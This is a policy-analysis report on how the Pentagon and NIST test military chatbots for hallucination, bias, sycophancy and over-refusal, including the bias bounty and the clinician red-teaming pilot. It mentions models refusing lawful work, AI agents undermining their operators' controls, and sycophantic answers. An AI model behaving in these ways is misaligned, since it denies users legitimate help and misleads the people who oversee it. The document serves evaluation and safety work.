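In September 2025, the developmental test office followed with the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It has sections on dynamic learning, "black box" components whose workings testers can't see, and metrics for AI models. According to the executive summary, black box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. This problem applies to chatbots as well as drones.

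However, the guidebook applies to machines that act in the physical world without continuous human control. It excludes business systems and "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it doesn't cover a chatbot that answers maintenance questions or summarizes patrol reports. A language model that plans a robot's route could fall within scope as part of the robot. The same model would be out of scope if it only suggested the route to a human driver, even though it might be just as likely to agree with the driver about a bridge.

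### Who has to follow any of this

The two guidebooks and the Chief Digital and AI Office's frameworks are not binding. An undated page on the developmental test office's website, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, states that formally approved policy "is not yet available" and directs readers to the guidebook in the meantime. A contract could still require, for example, metamorphic tests before each delivery.

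Some binding policy does apply to AI during development. DoD Instruction 5000.61 requires the Pentagon's components, such as the Army and Navy, to verify and validate the models and data that support its decisions, and to accredit them for a specific use. The instruction is mainly about simulations, but the Department of Defense guidebook interprets it as covering machine learning models and their training data too. On that reading, someone would have to approve the maintenance chatbot for use by mechanics, and could reasonably ask how it behaves when a mechanic is wrong. But in February 2025 there were no published procedures or standards for accrediting such models.

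The guidebook is less reliable on a second binding document, DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. One passage describes the directive's reviews before development and before fielding as mandatory for all AI-enabled programs, but elsewhere the guidebook correctly limits them to autonomous weapon systems. An office chatbot doesn't need a weapons review, so its developers can't count on one to catch behavioral problems.

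Congress has ordered a broader, department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, directs the Secretary to establish a cross-functional team on AI model assessment and oversight by June 1, 2026. The framework is due by June 1, 2027. Unlike a guidebook, the act binds the Secretary, but it will affect program managers mainly through the framework, which was not yet due in October 2026. The developmental test office's page mentions neither the team nor the framework, though it may predate both. Congress could change the deadlines in a later authorization act.

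## NIST's Generative AI Profile as a list of risks for defense use

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which the civilian agency NIST published on July 26, 2024, defines hallucination and suggests ways to test for it. The Pentagon's guidebook for testing AI during development never mentions hallucination. The profile is a companion to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations that build, buy or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the context and what could go wrong), measure, and manage (act on the results). A profile applies these functions to a particular sector or technology, in this case generative AI in any sector.

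NIST's Generative AI Profile (Autio et al.) lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and nuclear weapons, copyright infringement and the energy that models consume. Tables of suggested actions follow. Each action has a code, such as MS-2.5-003 for the third action under "Measure 2.5", and tags for the risks it addresses. The profile omits risks that lacked empirical evidence in 2024. It concentrates on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and tracing where content came from, so many of the actions concern watermarks and similar tools, which matter little to a maintenance crew.

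### Where the four behavioral risks fall

| Behavioral risk | Closest entry in the profile | Does the profile name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Confabulation | Yes |
| Bias | Harmful bias or homogenization | Yes for groups and languages, no for political slant |
| Sycophancy | Split between confabulation and human-AI configuration | No |
| Value conflict | None, though some actions deal with refusals | No |

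Of the risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile, hallucination fits defense use best. Autio and colleagues give the example of a false summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. A summary of patrol reports that invents a closed bridge is the same kind of failure. They also warn that a model may support a wrong answer with invented citations or reasoning, which makes readers more likely to trust the answer.

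A related entry, information integrity, covers content that doesn't separate fact from opinion or acknowledge uncertainty. If a scout writes that a bridge "may be closed" and the model's summary says it is closed, the model has removed the doubt without inventing anything. Most of this entry, however, is about disinformation campaigns.

The entry on bias covers gaps in how well a model performs across groups and languages. An army that uses a model to translate villagers' statements would need to know whether the model is less accurate in Pashto than in French. The entry also covers homogenization, which means that a model's outputs are too uniform. The profile also mentions "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organizations rely on one model and can all fail at the same time. If two headquarters draft their plans with the same chatbot and then check each other's work, they may miss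 an error that both plans share.

The profile has no entry for sycophancy, and the word doesn't appear in it. If the maintenance model agrees with a mechanic that a working fuel pump has failed, the false answer counts as confabulation, and the mechanic's trust in it counts as over-reliance, which the profile lists under human-AI configuration. Neither entry covers the fact that the model gave the false answer because the mechanic suggested it. Confabulation also includes output that contradicts the model's earlier statements in the same conversation. This would apply to a model that abandons a correct answer after pushback, but also to one that rightly changes its answer because of new evidence.

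The first public draft, by Autio and colleagues in April 2024, came closer to covering sycophancy. Its definition of human-AI configuration included "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" that result from programming or "anticipated human validation". A model that adjusts its answers to win approval would fit that description. The final definition omits the phrase and lists only human reactions, such as treating the system as a person, distrusting it without good reason, relying on it too much or becoming attached to it. The final text doesn't explain the change, but the decision to exclude speculative risks may have contributed, since deception is harder to demonstrate than error.

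The profile treats refusals mainly as a safeguard. Action GV-3.2-003 suggests that organizations define which queries a system should refuse, and MS-2.6-006 suggests checking that it properly handles queries about subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons creation. When the user is an instructor who teaches soldiers to spot roadside bombs, handling a query properly means answering it. An army could adapt GV-3.2-003 by listing the lawful requests that a model should answer and counting how many it refuses. The profile comes closest to recognizing harm from an unhelpful model in its remark that people in distress react badly when chatbots fail to help them.

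### What a tester would do and record

In the simplest of the relevant tests, Action MP-2.3-001, the tester compares a model's output with known correct answers and adds other checks, such as human review. For the maintenance model, the tester asks the 1,000 neutral questions, marks the replies against the repair manual and finds that 900 are correct, an accuracy of 90%.

Action MS-2.5-003 calls for checking the sources and citations in a model's output, both before deployment and during use. Suppose a model's answers cite repair manuals 500 times, and a tester who looks up every citation finds that 30 refer to pages that don't exist and 20 refer to real pages that don't support the claim. The overall fault rate is 10%, but the tester should record the two kinds of fault separately because they may have different causes. This rate of behavior shows more than a percent-correct score, but it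 comes from only one set of conditions. A dispositional test would compare questions that the manuals answer with questions they don't, to see whether the model invents more citations when no real source exists.

The most developed tests are for bias. Action MS-2.11-002 suggests red-teaming with counterfactual prompts, which change a detail such as a person's gender, and "low-context" prompts, which use terms such as "bad guys" with little other information. A tester might run a dispositional test by asking a model 200 times for a training scenario in which a patrol meets some bad guys, recording the religion or ethnicity the model gives them, and repeating the test with the patrol in another country. Action MS-2.11-001 suggests ready-made benchmarks, including Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun.

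These bias tests vary the people in the text, but a sycophancy test has to vary the user's beliefs. Another action, MS-2.9-001, carries the confabulation tag and lists counterfactual prompts among the techniques for explaining a model's output. A tester could use such prompts to check for sycophancy, for example by adding a mechanic's false claim to a question and seeing if the answer changes. But the action only calls for applying the techniques and documenting the results, so a team could follow it with a few examples, without measuring how often the answer changes.

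MS-2.13-001 gives more general advice that would help with all four risks. It suggests showing that each metric measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and estimating the metric's error. A program that used its 90% score as evidence that crews can rely on the model would then have to explain why neutral questions can stand in for questions from mechanics who already have a diagnosis in mind. In an appendix, Autio and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use. They suggest field tests, which with enough users can estimate how likely a harm is.

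### Defense bodies use the framework more than the profile

The Pentagon draws on the profile's parent framework. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) publishes a Responsible AI Toolkit, and CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* names the NIST framework as one of the toolkit's main sources. According to a Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense, NIST also gave CDAO feedback on the toolkit. CDAO was then planning versions for generative AI.

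There is much less evidence that defense bodies have adopted the profile itself, and none appears to have made it compulsory. CDAO launched its Generative AI Toolkit in December 2024, five months after NIST published the profile, but the announcement, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), presents the toolkit as a way to implement the Pentagon's own memo on generative AI.

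That could change through procurement. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance when writing that framework, because it has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards mandatory. The forecast is plausible, but the framework concerns security, so its rules are more likely to cover stolen model files than sycophancy, such as a chatbot agreeing with a mistaken mechanic.

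### A shared vocabulary without limits

The profile would still be useful to armies as a shared vocabulary. A company that sells the same chatbot to a hospital and an army could use one definition of confabulation when reporting to both, and the army could compare bids more easily. The tags also let a program manager find the actions that address a particular risk. NIST later cited the profile in a report from ARIA, its program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.

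The drawback is that people tend to test only for the listed risks. If a contracting officer wrote a test plan with one part for each of the twelve risks, it would have a part on energy use but none on sycophancy.

The profile also sets no limits. Action GV-1.3-002 leaves each organization to establish minimum thresholds for deciding whether to deploy a model, and MG-3.2-009 suggests retraining or retiring models that fall outside the organization's limits. An army could use these actions to enforce a 5% ceiling on abandoned answers, but a 50% ceiling would also follow the profile. NIST has a good reason for not choosing a number, because risk depends on how bad an error would be as well as how often it happens. A 5% rate might be acceptable in a tool that drafts newsletters but not in one that plans medical evacuations.

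The profile fits combat uses less well. NIST describes the parent framework as "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic", which works for an assistant that drafts emails in the Pentagon or in a bank. But the profile lists making offensive cyber operations easier as a risk, and a military cyber unit might buy a model to do exactly that. A test plan copied from the list could therefore give the model credit for refusing the unit's lawful work. The list also has no separate entry for mistaking a civilian for a combatant, which an army would probably rank near the top of its own.

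A defense profile could fix much of this by keeping the measurement methods and replacing the list of harms. NIST is already adapting its framework for AI in critical infrastructure and released a concept note for that profile in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

### Newer NIST guidance on language models

NIST's later work has made accuracy testing more rigorous but has done less to measure tendencies such as sycophancy. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, in which software runs the questions and scores the answers. This format would suit sycophancy tests, since software can easily add a user's false claim to every question. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's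 *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on the reliability of AI agents.

A companion report, AI 800-3, is about the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks and analyzed the results with generalized linear mixed models. A simple model of this family is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d

Here p is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The analyst treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, so they can estimate how uncertain a score is and how much of the variation comes from the questions. NIST uses the method to estimate what it calls "generalized accuracy".

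One more term would let the same method measure sycophancy:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d + βx

The variable x is 1 if the user made a false claim and 0 otherwise, and β measures how much the claim changes the odds. For the maintenance model, the odds of a correct answer fell from 900:100 to 700:300. Ignoring differences in difficulty, β is about −1.35, so a false claim cut the odds by 74%. This is a net effect, so it doesn't replace the question-by-question comparison.

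In July 2026, NIST opened a voluntary testing program called AI Technology Evaluation. It tests models on data that developers are not meant to train on, Defense One (2026) reported. This data resembles the independent test set in the Pentagon's operational test manual. The first tasks measure models' ability to analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Refusals get little attention in this kind of guidance. A best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, classes refusal testing as a type of red-teaming and leaves it out of scope. Red-teamers usually test whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, not which lawful tasks the safeguards block.

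Recent work on incidents deals more directly with behavior. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and confirming that it is contained before the agents resume work. These steps help after a behavior has appeared but don't estimate how often it will occur. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering an incident guide that would cover malfunctions and other unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. Such a guide could give units a standard way to report a chatbot that confirmed a wrong diagnosis.

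Later guidance may be hard to find under the old names. After an executive order on terminology, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST (2026) also released a November draft on attacks against machine learning as a "Super Intelligence" report, numbered SP 2400-102.

### The profile remains while NIST revises its parent

NIST does not appear to have revised or withdrawn the profile. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for it, but NIST's framework page still listed the profile in June 2026.

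The parent framework is under revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST made the same changes to the profile, they would affect the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts, and perhaps the actions on bias. Losing the bias actions would especially hurt behavioral testing, because they contain the profile's clearest examples of dispositional tests.

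The same plan also calls for NIST to evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). An accuracy score on mathematics or coding would reveal neither, so NIST's evaluators will need questions designed to bring out a political slant.

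## The Pentagon's Generative AI Toolkit

The Pentagon's guidance for generative AI includes the Generative AI Toolkit, which the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced on December 11, 2024. The toolkit is a questionnaire for project teams, with a list of software that can help them answer it. It covers hallucination, performance and calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right). It does not mention sycophancy by name, and teams set every pass mark themselves.

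### Task Force Lima and the Guidelines and Guardrails memo

In August 2023, the deputy secretary of defense created Task Force Lima within CDAO to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI, particularly language models, according to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). Defense One (2024) reported that the task force had 18 months. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force*, made CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate the chair. Other participants included the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The task force could recommend rules, but setting them was up to the department's policy-making bodies.

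Pentagon leaders issued interim guidance on generative AI before the task force finished its work. DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI* reported that they sent it to all parts of the department in late 2023 and that the task force would provide more detail later. In July 2024, CDAO's head, Radha Plumb, said the task force's recommendations would help her office choose which uses to try first and what limits to set on them.

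The toolkit puts into practice a separate memo, *Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which advises the department's components on dealing with the risks of generative AI early. The phrase "to inform governance" suggests advice rather than orders, but the memo has had some influence. Marine Corps guidance, for example, defines which kinds of generative AI it covers by referring to the risks in the memo.

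### Seven stages, with Gates along the way

The toolkit covers seven stages of a project: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. The first digit of an item's number gives its stage, so item 5.1.6 belongs to testing.

Before any of this, a prescreening guide helps the team decide whether generative AI is the right technology. This step may be the toolkit's most effective protection against hallucination. If mechanics only need to find the part number for a fuel pump, a searchable parts catalog will do, without the risk of an invented number. The team would need a language model only for questions the catalog can't answer, such as what might cause a particular noise.

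CDAO took the structure and much of the content of the generative AI toolkit from its general toolkit for AI projects, released in November 2023, and added 33 tools for generative AI. The guide to the earlier toolkit, the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, describes a process called SHIELD, named after the initials of its six activities. The project team begins by writing "statements of concern", short summaries of risks or opportunities, and follows each one through the project.

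This process would suit sycophancy well. The team behind the vehicle-maintenance model could list the risk that the model may confirm a mechanic's wrong diagnosis. It would then choose a measure, such as the share of correct answers the model abandons after a false claim, and might find that the share is 22%. The engineers would try a fix, repeat the test and record both results. After deployment, they would keep checking whether the rate had risen. The process also assigns roles for each item, so the engineers, the program manager and the test specialists know who is responsible.

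But the team will measure sycophancy only if someone writes it down as a concern in the first step, and no question in the toolkit would prompt anyone to do so. An engineer who has read the research will probably think of it, but a logistics officer buying a chatbot for the first time may not.

The Department of Defense guide labels some items "Gate" and advises teams to address these before they move to the next stage. It warns that some Gates need more specific metrics or thresholds, which it leaves to each project's staff because they know what is appropriate for their case. CDAO recommends the Gates for every project and lets teams choose among the other items.

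This flexibility makes sense because a team of two building a tool to summarize meetings would otherwise waste weeks on questions meant for a weapons program. But the flexibility also makes the choice of Gates very important, because a busy team may complete only those. The Department of Defense web app for the general toolkit has a button that hides everything except the Gates.

### The behavioral items

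Five items come closest to testing for behavioral risks.

| Item | Stage | Subject | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.6 | Assessment | Whether operators understand hallucination | No |
| 4.1.9 | Development or acquisition | Systematic inaccuracies | No |
| 5.1.6 | Testing | Performance, with benchmarks such as MMLU and SQuAD | Yes |
| 5.1.8 | Testing | Systematic inaccuracies | No |
| 5.1.13 | Testing | Calibration | Yes |

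None of them sets a pass mark. A team that uses only the Gates will measure performance and calibration but skip the questions about hallucination and systematic inaccuracies.

Item 3.1.6 is about the people who will use the model. A team could answer yes because every operator has seen a training slide that explains hallucination. Better evidence would come from giving operators 20 summaries, five of which contain an invented detail, and counting how many of the five they catch. That test still wouldn't measure how often the model invents details. The item also comes two stages before testing, when the team may not yet have an error rate to give the operators.

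Items 4.1.9 and 5.1.8 are more promising. An inaccuracy is systematic if it follows a pattern, so testers have to sort the errors by some attribute, such as equipment type, to find one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 maintenance questions concern one type of truck, and the model gets 60 of those wrong but only 40 of the other 900. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but its error rate is 60% for that truck and about 4% for everything else. The engineers could then check whether the truck's manual was missing from the model's sources.

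The same method would reveal sycophancy if the tester sorted the errors by what the user believed. The maintenance model is wrong on 10% of neutral questions and 30% of questions that come with a false claim, which is a systematic inaccuracy. But the tester has to think to vary the user's belief, and most people asked about systematic inaccuracies will think first of subjects, locations or groups of people. If every test question is neutral, sorting the results afterward will not reveal sycophancy.

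The subject comes up in both development and testing, so a team could use the first check as a baseline for the second to see whether a fix had worked. Unfortunately, neither item is a Gate.

### What the performance Gate measures

Item 5.1.6 refers teams to well-known benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and security studies. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. In SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), the model receives a passage from Wikipedia and a question whose correct answer is a phrase from the passage.

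Both produce accuracy metrics. An army could use MMLU to check whether a model has broad knowledge, which is useful when comparing two products, but none of the benchmark's subjects is vehicle repair. The questions have also been public for years, so they can't serve as an independent test set.

SQuAD is closer to the work of summarizing reports, but one of its two scores, F1, can hide a serious mistake. F1 here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "left rear brake line" and the model answers "right rear brake line", three of the four words match. Precision and recall are both 75%, so F1 is 75%, even though the mechanic would inspect the wrong side of the truck. SQuAD's other score, exact match, would give the answer zero. A team that reports only F1 could miss that a model regularly confuses left and right.

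A later version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage can't answer, and the model should decline to answer them. This is a simple test for one kind of hallucination, because testers can compare how the model behaves when the passage contains the answer and when it doesn't. A team could build its own version from patrol reports, with half the questions about bridges that no report mentions.

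A team could easily convert MMLU into a matched test for sycophancy, in which the user favors one of the wrong options, but it can pass through the Gate without doing so. There is no pass mark, so a team whose model scores 60% can go ahead if it decides that is enough.

### A calibrated model can still be sycophantic

Of the two Gates, the one on calibration has more to do with behavior. A mechanic who sees that a model is only 55% sure will probably check the manual. If the model claims to be 95% sure and is wrong a third of the time, the mechanic will check too rarely. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into groups by the model's stated confidence and calculates:

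ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, N is the total number of answers, and the two values between the bars are the group's accuracy and its average stated confidence. A score of zero means confidence and accuracy match in every group.

A sycophantic model can get a perfect calibration score. Suppose the maintenance model says it is 80% confident in every answer, and the test mixes the 1,000 neutral questions with the 1,000 that include a false claim. The model gets 900 of the first set right and 700 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%, so the calibration error is zero. But the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points on the neutral questions and overconfident by 10 points on those with a false claim. A tester would have to score the two sets separately to find these errors.

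Scoring the two sets separately doesn't fully solve the problem. A model could lower its confidence to 70% whenever a user makes a false claim and raise it to 90% otherwise. It would be perfectly calibrated on both sets but still abandon 200 correct answers. The lower figure would help an attentive mechanic, so calibration does reduce the harm, but it doesn't measure how far the model gives in.

Some commercial chatbots don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so testers may estimate confidence by asking the same question ten times and measuring how often the answers agree. If the question contains a mechanic's wrong diagnosis, a very sycophantic model may agree with it all ten times and get a high confidence figure for a wrong answer.

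### Sycophancy tests in the tools list

The toolkit never mentions sycophancy by name, but TrustLLM, one of the optional tools it lists, tests for it. TrustLLM is a 2024 academic benchmark that covers truthfulness, safety, fairness and several other qualities. Its truthfulness tests include a part on sycophancy, in which the user describes a persona or states a preference, and the tester checks whether the model's answer changes to suit. Another part, on "adversarial factuality", is very close to what the maintenance team needs. It puts a false statement into the user's message and checks whether the model corrects it.

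TrustLLM also tests for excessive caution. It asks harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and counts refusals. This test is relevant to value conflicts, which none of the five behavioral items covers, but it only catches models that misunderstand a question. The veterans' queries that FitzGerald's team used are a much better test for refusals that come from limits set by the developer.

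DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark, is also on the list. It covers toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness, but has no separate test for sycophancy. Its stereotype test is a good example of a dispositional test. The model must agree or disagree with stereotyped statements about various groups under three sets of background instructions. One set is neutral, another tells the model that it need not follow its content policy, and the third pushes it toward bias against a particular group. A model that rejects every stereotype under neutral instructions may accept many under the others.

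A team that ran all of TrustLLM could learn that its model is sycophantic, even though the toolkit does not discuss sycophancy. But the team could just as easily choose a different tool. Many of the tools in the general toolkit are open-source examples, and the Department of Defense guide says that including them is not an endorsement. Staff still need the normal approvals before installing any of them, so running an unfamiliar benchmark may involve paperwork that a program manager would rather avoid.

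The benchmarks are also limited because their questions are public, like MMLU's, and come from civilian life. Neither tests, for example, how a model responds to a colonel who is wrong about a fuel pump. TrustLLM may be most useful as a template. The team could keep its format and write new questions from its own manuals.

### The arithmetic of DAGR

A team can rank its concerns using the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), which underlies the SHIELD process. Under the guide, teams consider social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors, as well as how one risk can affect another. They then score each risk by its severity and likelihood.

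An extreme risk that is "likely" scores 12, and one that is "very unlikely" scores 4. These figures fit a simple product:

risk score = severity × likelihood

with 4 for extreme severity, 3 for "likely" and 1 for "very unlikely". A fix that moves the risk from "likely" to "very unlikely" therefore cuts the score by two-thirds.

The lowest likelihood band is too wide, at about 0% to 20%. A failure that happens once in 10 answers gets the same likelihood rating as one that happens once in 100,000. If troops put 100,000 questions to a chatbot in a week, the first rate means 10,000 failures and the second means one, but the extreme risk scores 4 in both cases.

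Scoring in bands can also give credit for a small improvement and none for a larger one. If engineers cut the maintenance model's rate of abandoned answers from 22% to 18%, they save 38 answers and the risk drops into the lowest band. If they then cut the rate to 0.1%, they save another 161 answers, but the score doesn't change. A program manager who watched only the score would stop paying for fixes after the first one.

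MIL-STD-882E, an older Pentagon standard for system safety, handles this better. It suggests probability levels that shrink by factors of ten or more. Under its example scale, a probability of 1 in 10 is "frequent" and 1 in 100,000 is "remote", three levels lower. Engineers need to distinguish between low probabilities because a severe failure can be unacceptable even when it is rare, whether it occurs in brakes, an ejection seat or a chatbot that helps plan medical evacuations.

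A team also has to decide what the probability refers to. Suppose the chance of a dangerous answer is 1 in 100,000, and a unit asks 250,000 questions a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in the year is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The same risk is "very unlikely" in any one answer but close to certain over a year. Two honest teams could therefore give the same chatbot very different scores if one rated the risk per answer and the other rated it per year.

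DAGR warns that it is not a go/no-go test. Its broad bands make sense at the start of a project, when nobody has any data and the team only needs to decide which of 15 concerns to look at first. A concern that scores 12 should generally come before one that scores 4. Once testers have measured a rate, though, the team should report it beside the score, because the score alone leaves out most of what the test found.

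### Its standing, and the question of GenAI.mil

The general toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority, according to its Department of Defense guide. CDAO describes the generative version as a technical resource for a "federated approach", which leaves much of the governance to the department's components. An official has to authorize software before it runs on a military network, and the guide suggests that a completed assessment would provide useful documents for that decision. The official could ask for a measured rate of sycophancy, but the toolkit gives no reason to expect one in those documents.

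CDAO promised regular updates to the generative toolkit and planned to merge it into the general toolkit's web app. Future versions of the general toolkit were to include advice on benchmarks and metrics for common models, and a tool for deciding who is accountable for setting and passing the Gates. Those additions would address two of the main weaknesses, but it is unclear how far CDAO has carried them out. In April 2025, FedTech's *Building Responsible AI for Agencies* reported that the general toolkit was influencing how AI was used across the federal government. This is evidence of interest in the general toolkit, but it doesn't establish whether the Pentagon still maintained or used the generative one in 2026.

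The obvious place to use the toolkit would have been GenAI.mil, the department-wide chatbot platform, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. It is also unclear whether anyone did. The lack of a published assessment would be weak evidence that nobody did, because the Department of Defense web app doesn't store users' answers. Teams download their answers as a file, which they can keep to themselves.

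GenAI.mil would also have been an awkward fit for the toolkit, which calls for each project to choose metrics and thresholds suited to a definite purpose. GenAI.mil serves the whole department and has thousands of purposes. One employee uses it to shorten an email and another to check a fuel calculation, so no single limit on abandoned answers would suit both. The prescreening guide has a similar problem because the department has already bought the chatbot, and each employee now decides several times a day whether it is the right technology for a task.

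A workable assessment would probably need two levels. CDAO could test each model on the platform once for general tendencies, such as how often it gives in to a mistaken user, and publish the rates within the department. Units with riskier tasks could then add questions from their own work and set their own limits. The toolkit's stages could accommodate both levels, but someone would have to add sycophancy to the list of concerns.

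## Crowdsourced red-teaming and bias bounties for military chatbots

A team that follows the Generative AI Toolkit can test only for problems it has thought of, but a crowd of testers may find others. CDAO has tried crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many people deliberately try to make a system fail, on language models at least twice. In early 2024 it offered the public prize money for finding biased answers from a chatbot, and that fall it had military clinicians look for failures in models that might one day help in military hospitals. Both exercises found bad behavior, but the published results don't show how often it occurs.

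### A bounty for biased answers

Bias bounties are modeled on a practice in cybersecurity, where organizations pay outsiders to report flaws in their software. The Pentagon has done this since 2016. ExecutiveGov reported that in the summer of 2023, CDAO asked companies for two-page proposals to run a similar program for bias in a generative AI system.

The contest opened on January 29, 2024, with $24,000 in prize money. Two software firms, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran it using an open-source chatbot, and anyone could register, even without coding experience. CDAO gave the closing date as February 27, but the event's website gave March 11, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots*.

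Contestants had to find "protected class bias". The contest brief, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), defined this as output with a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects. This is narrower than the Pentagon's usual definition of bias as systematic error. The definition suited the contest poorly because people submitted individual conversations, while judging whether an impact is disproportionate requires comparing outcomes across groups. A chatbot that picks three men from a list of five officer candidates may be biased, or it may have picked the three candidates with the best records or the first three names on the list.

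The fullest account of the contest is securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, a blog post by the security researcher who won it. Contestants typed imaginary but plausible military tasks into a chat window and pressed a button to report a biased reply. Bugcrowd's staff checked and prioritized each report, and ConductorAI scored it with a rubric. Some reports also went to "the client", presumably CDAO, for a decision. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a prize round, where the top three won most of the money. If all 35 places filled, the qualifying round alone produced at least 175 valid findings, but no overall total appears to be public.

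The winner submitted 150 findings. When he asked which companies' proposals should move forward, the model regularly favored companies led by men with Anglo-Saxon names. It also discriminated against pregnant women, gave human resources work to women and software work to men, and chose young men for an imaginary medical research project even though the prompt told it to pick a diverse group.

The winner found the judging inconsistent. The judges threw out replies that contained words such as "might" or "likely", including several that called women "likely to be caretakers in the home". This rule has a large effect on the count of biased replies, because a model could suggest that women "may" be less suited to command and still pass, even though a personnel officer might act on the suggestion. ConductorAI also changed some rules before the prize round, so totals from the two rounds wouldn't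 be comparable. The winner credited the organizers with running the first contest of its kind, and wrote that both firms told him they had learned a lot from his reports.

In one rejected report, a tester asked the model which policies the Pentagon would need to change if abortion law changed. The model declined because of its programming, then repeated the word "rules" over and over. The judges marked the report "Not Applicable", which was correct under the brief because a refusal isn't bias against a protected class. But a personnel office planning for a change in the law would want to know about the refusal.

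The winner also came close to measuring a rate. He got the model to select the same three people out of five ten times in a row, and calculated that this would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time. He doesn't explain the figure, and the real chance is far smaller. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the probability that ten random selections all match is:

10 × (1/10)¹⁰ = 1 in 1,000,000,000

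However, a matching answer shows only that the model is consistent. Many chatbots give nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, whether or not the choice is fair. To demonstrate bias, a tester must shuffle the list, swap the names between otherwise identical records, and see whether the selection follows the names. The winner says he held some factors constant while changing others, which is the right approach, but he gives no rates from those tests.

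CDAO said a second bounty would soon follow. Its list of news through July 16, 2024, includes only the first. The office later referred to a bounty exercise in "the spring of 2024", which could mean a second contest or be a loose reference to the first.

### Clinicians test three chatbots

The second experiment was a pilot of the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) Assurance Program. The military health system completed it with CDAO in the fall of 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that specializes in evaluating algorithms, ran the pilot.

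CDAO (2025) announced that more than 200 people took part in the exercise, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. Participants compared how three popular language models summarized clinical notes and gave medical advice, and reported more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers who had expressed interest after an announcement. They were told to imitate real situations, such as summarizing a patient's record, using fictional patients. The organizers masked the models' identities. A Pentagon spokesperson said the findings included "bias related to demographics" but gave few other details.

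The 800 findings are hard to interpret because the public accounts don't give the number of attempts, the judging method, or a breakdown by model, task or type of failure. The accounts don't mention hallucination or sycophancy, though a doctor who talked a chatbot into recommending the wrong dose could have found either. They also don't mention prize money, so the volunteers probably had less reason than the bounty hunters to submit many versions of the same flaw.

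### What 800 findings can show

A single finding shows that a model can produce a certain reply to a certain prompt. In cybersecurity, one finding is often enough, because an attacker needs only one vulnerability and the owner can usually patch it. CDAO's playbook for ordinary bug bounties has the system's owner start fixing reported flaws during the contest and finish afterward. Bias in a chatbot can rarely be fixed by repairing one line of code. Almost any language model will also produce some bad replies if enough people try to provoke them, so a hospital choosing a model needs to know how often bad replies occur.

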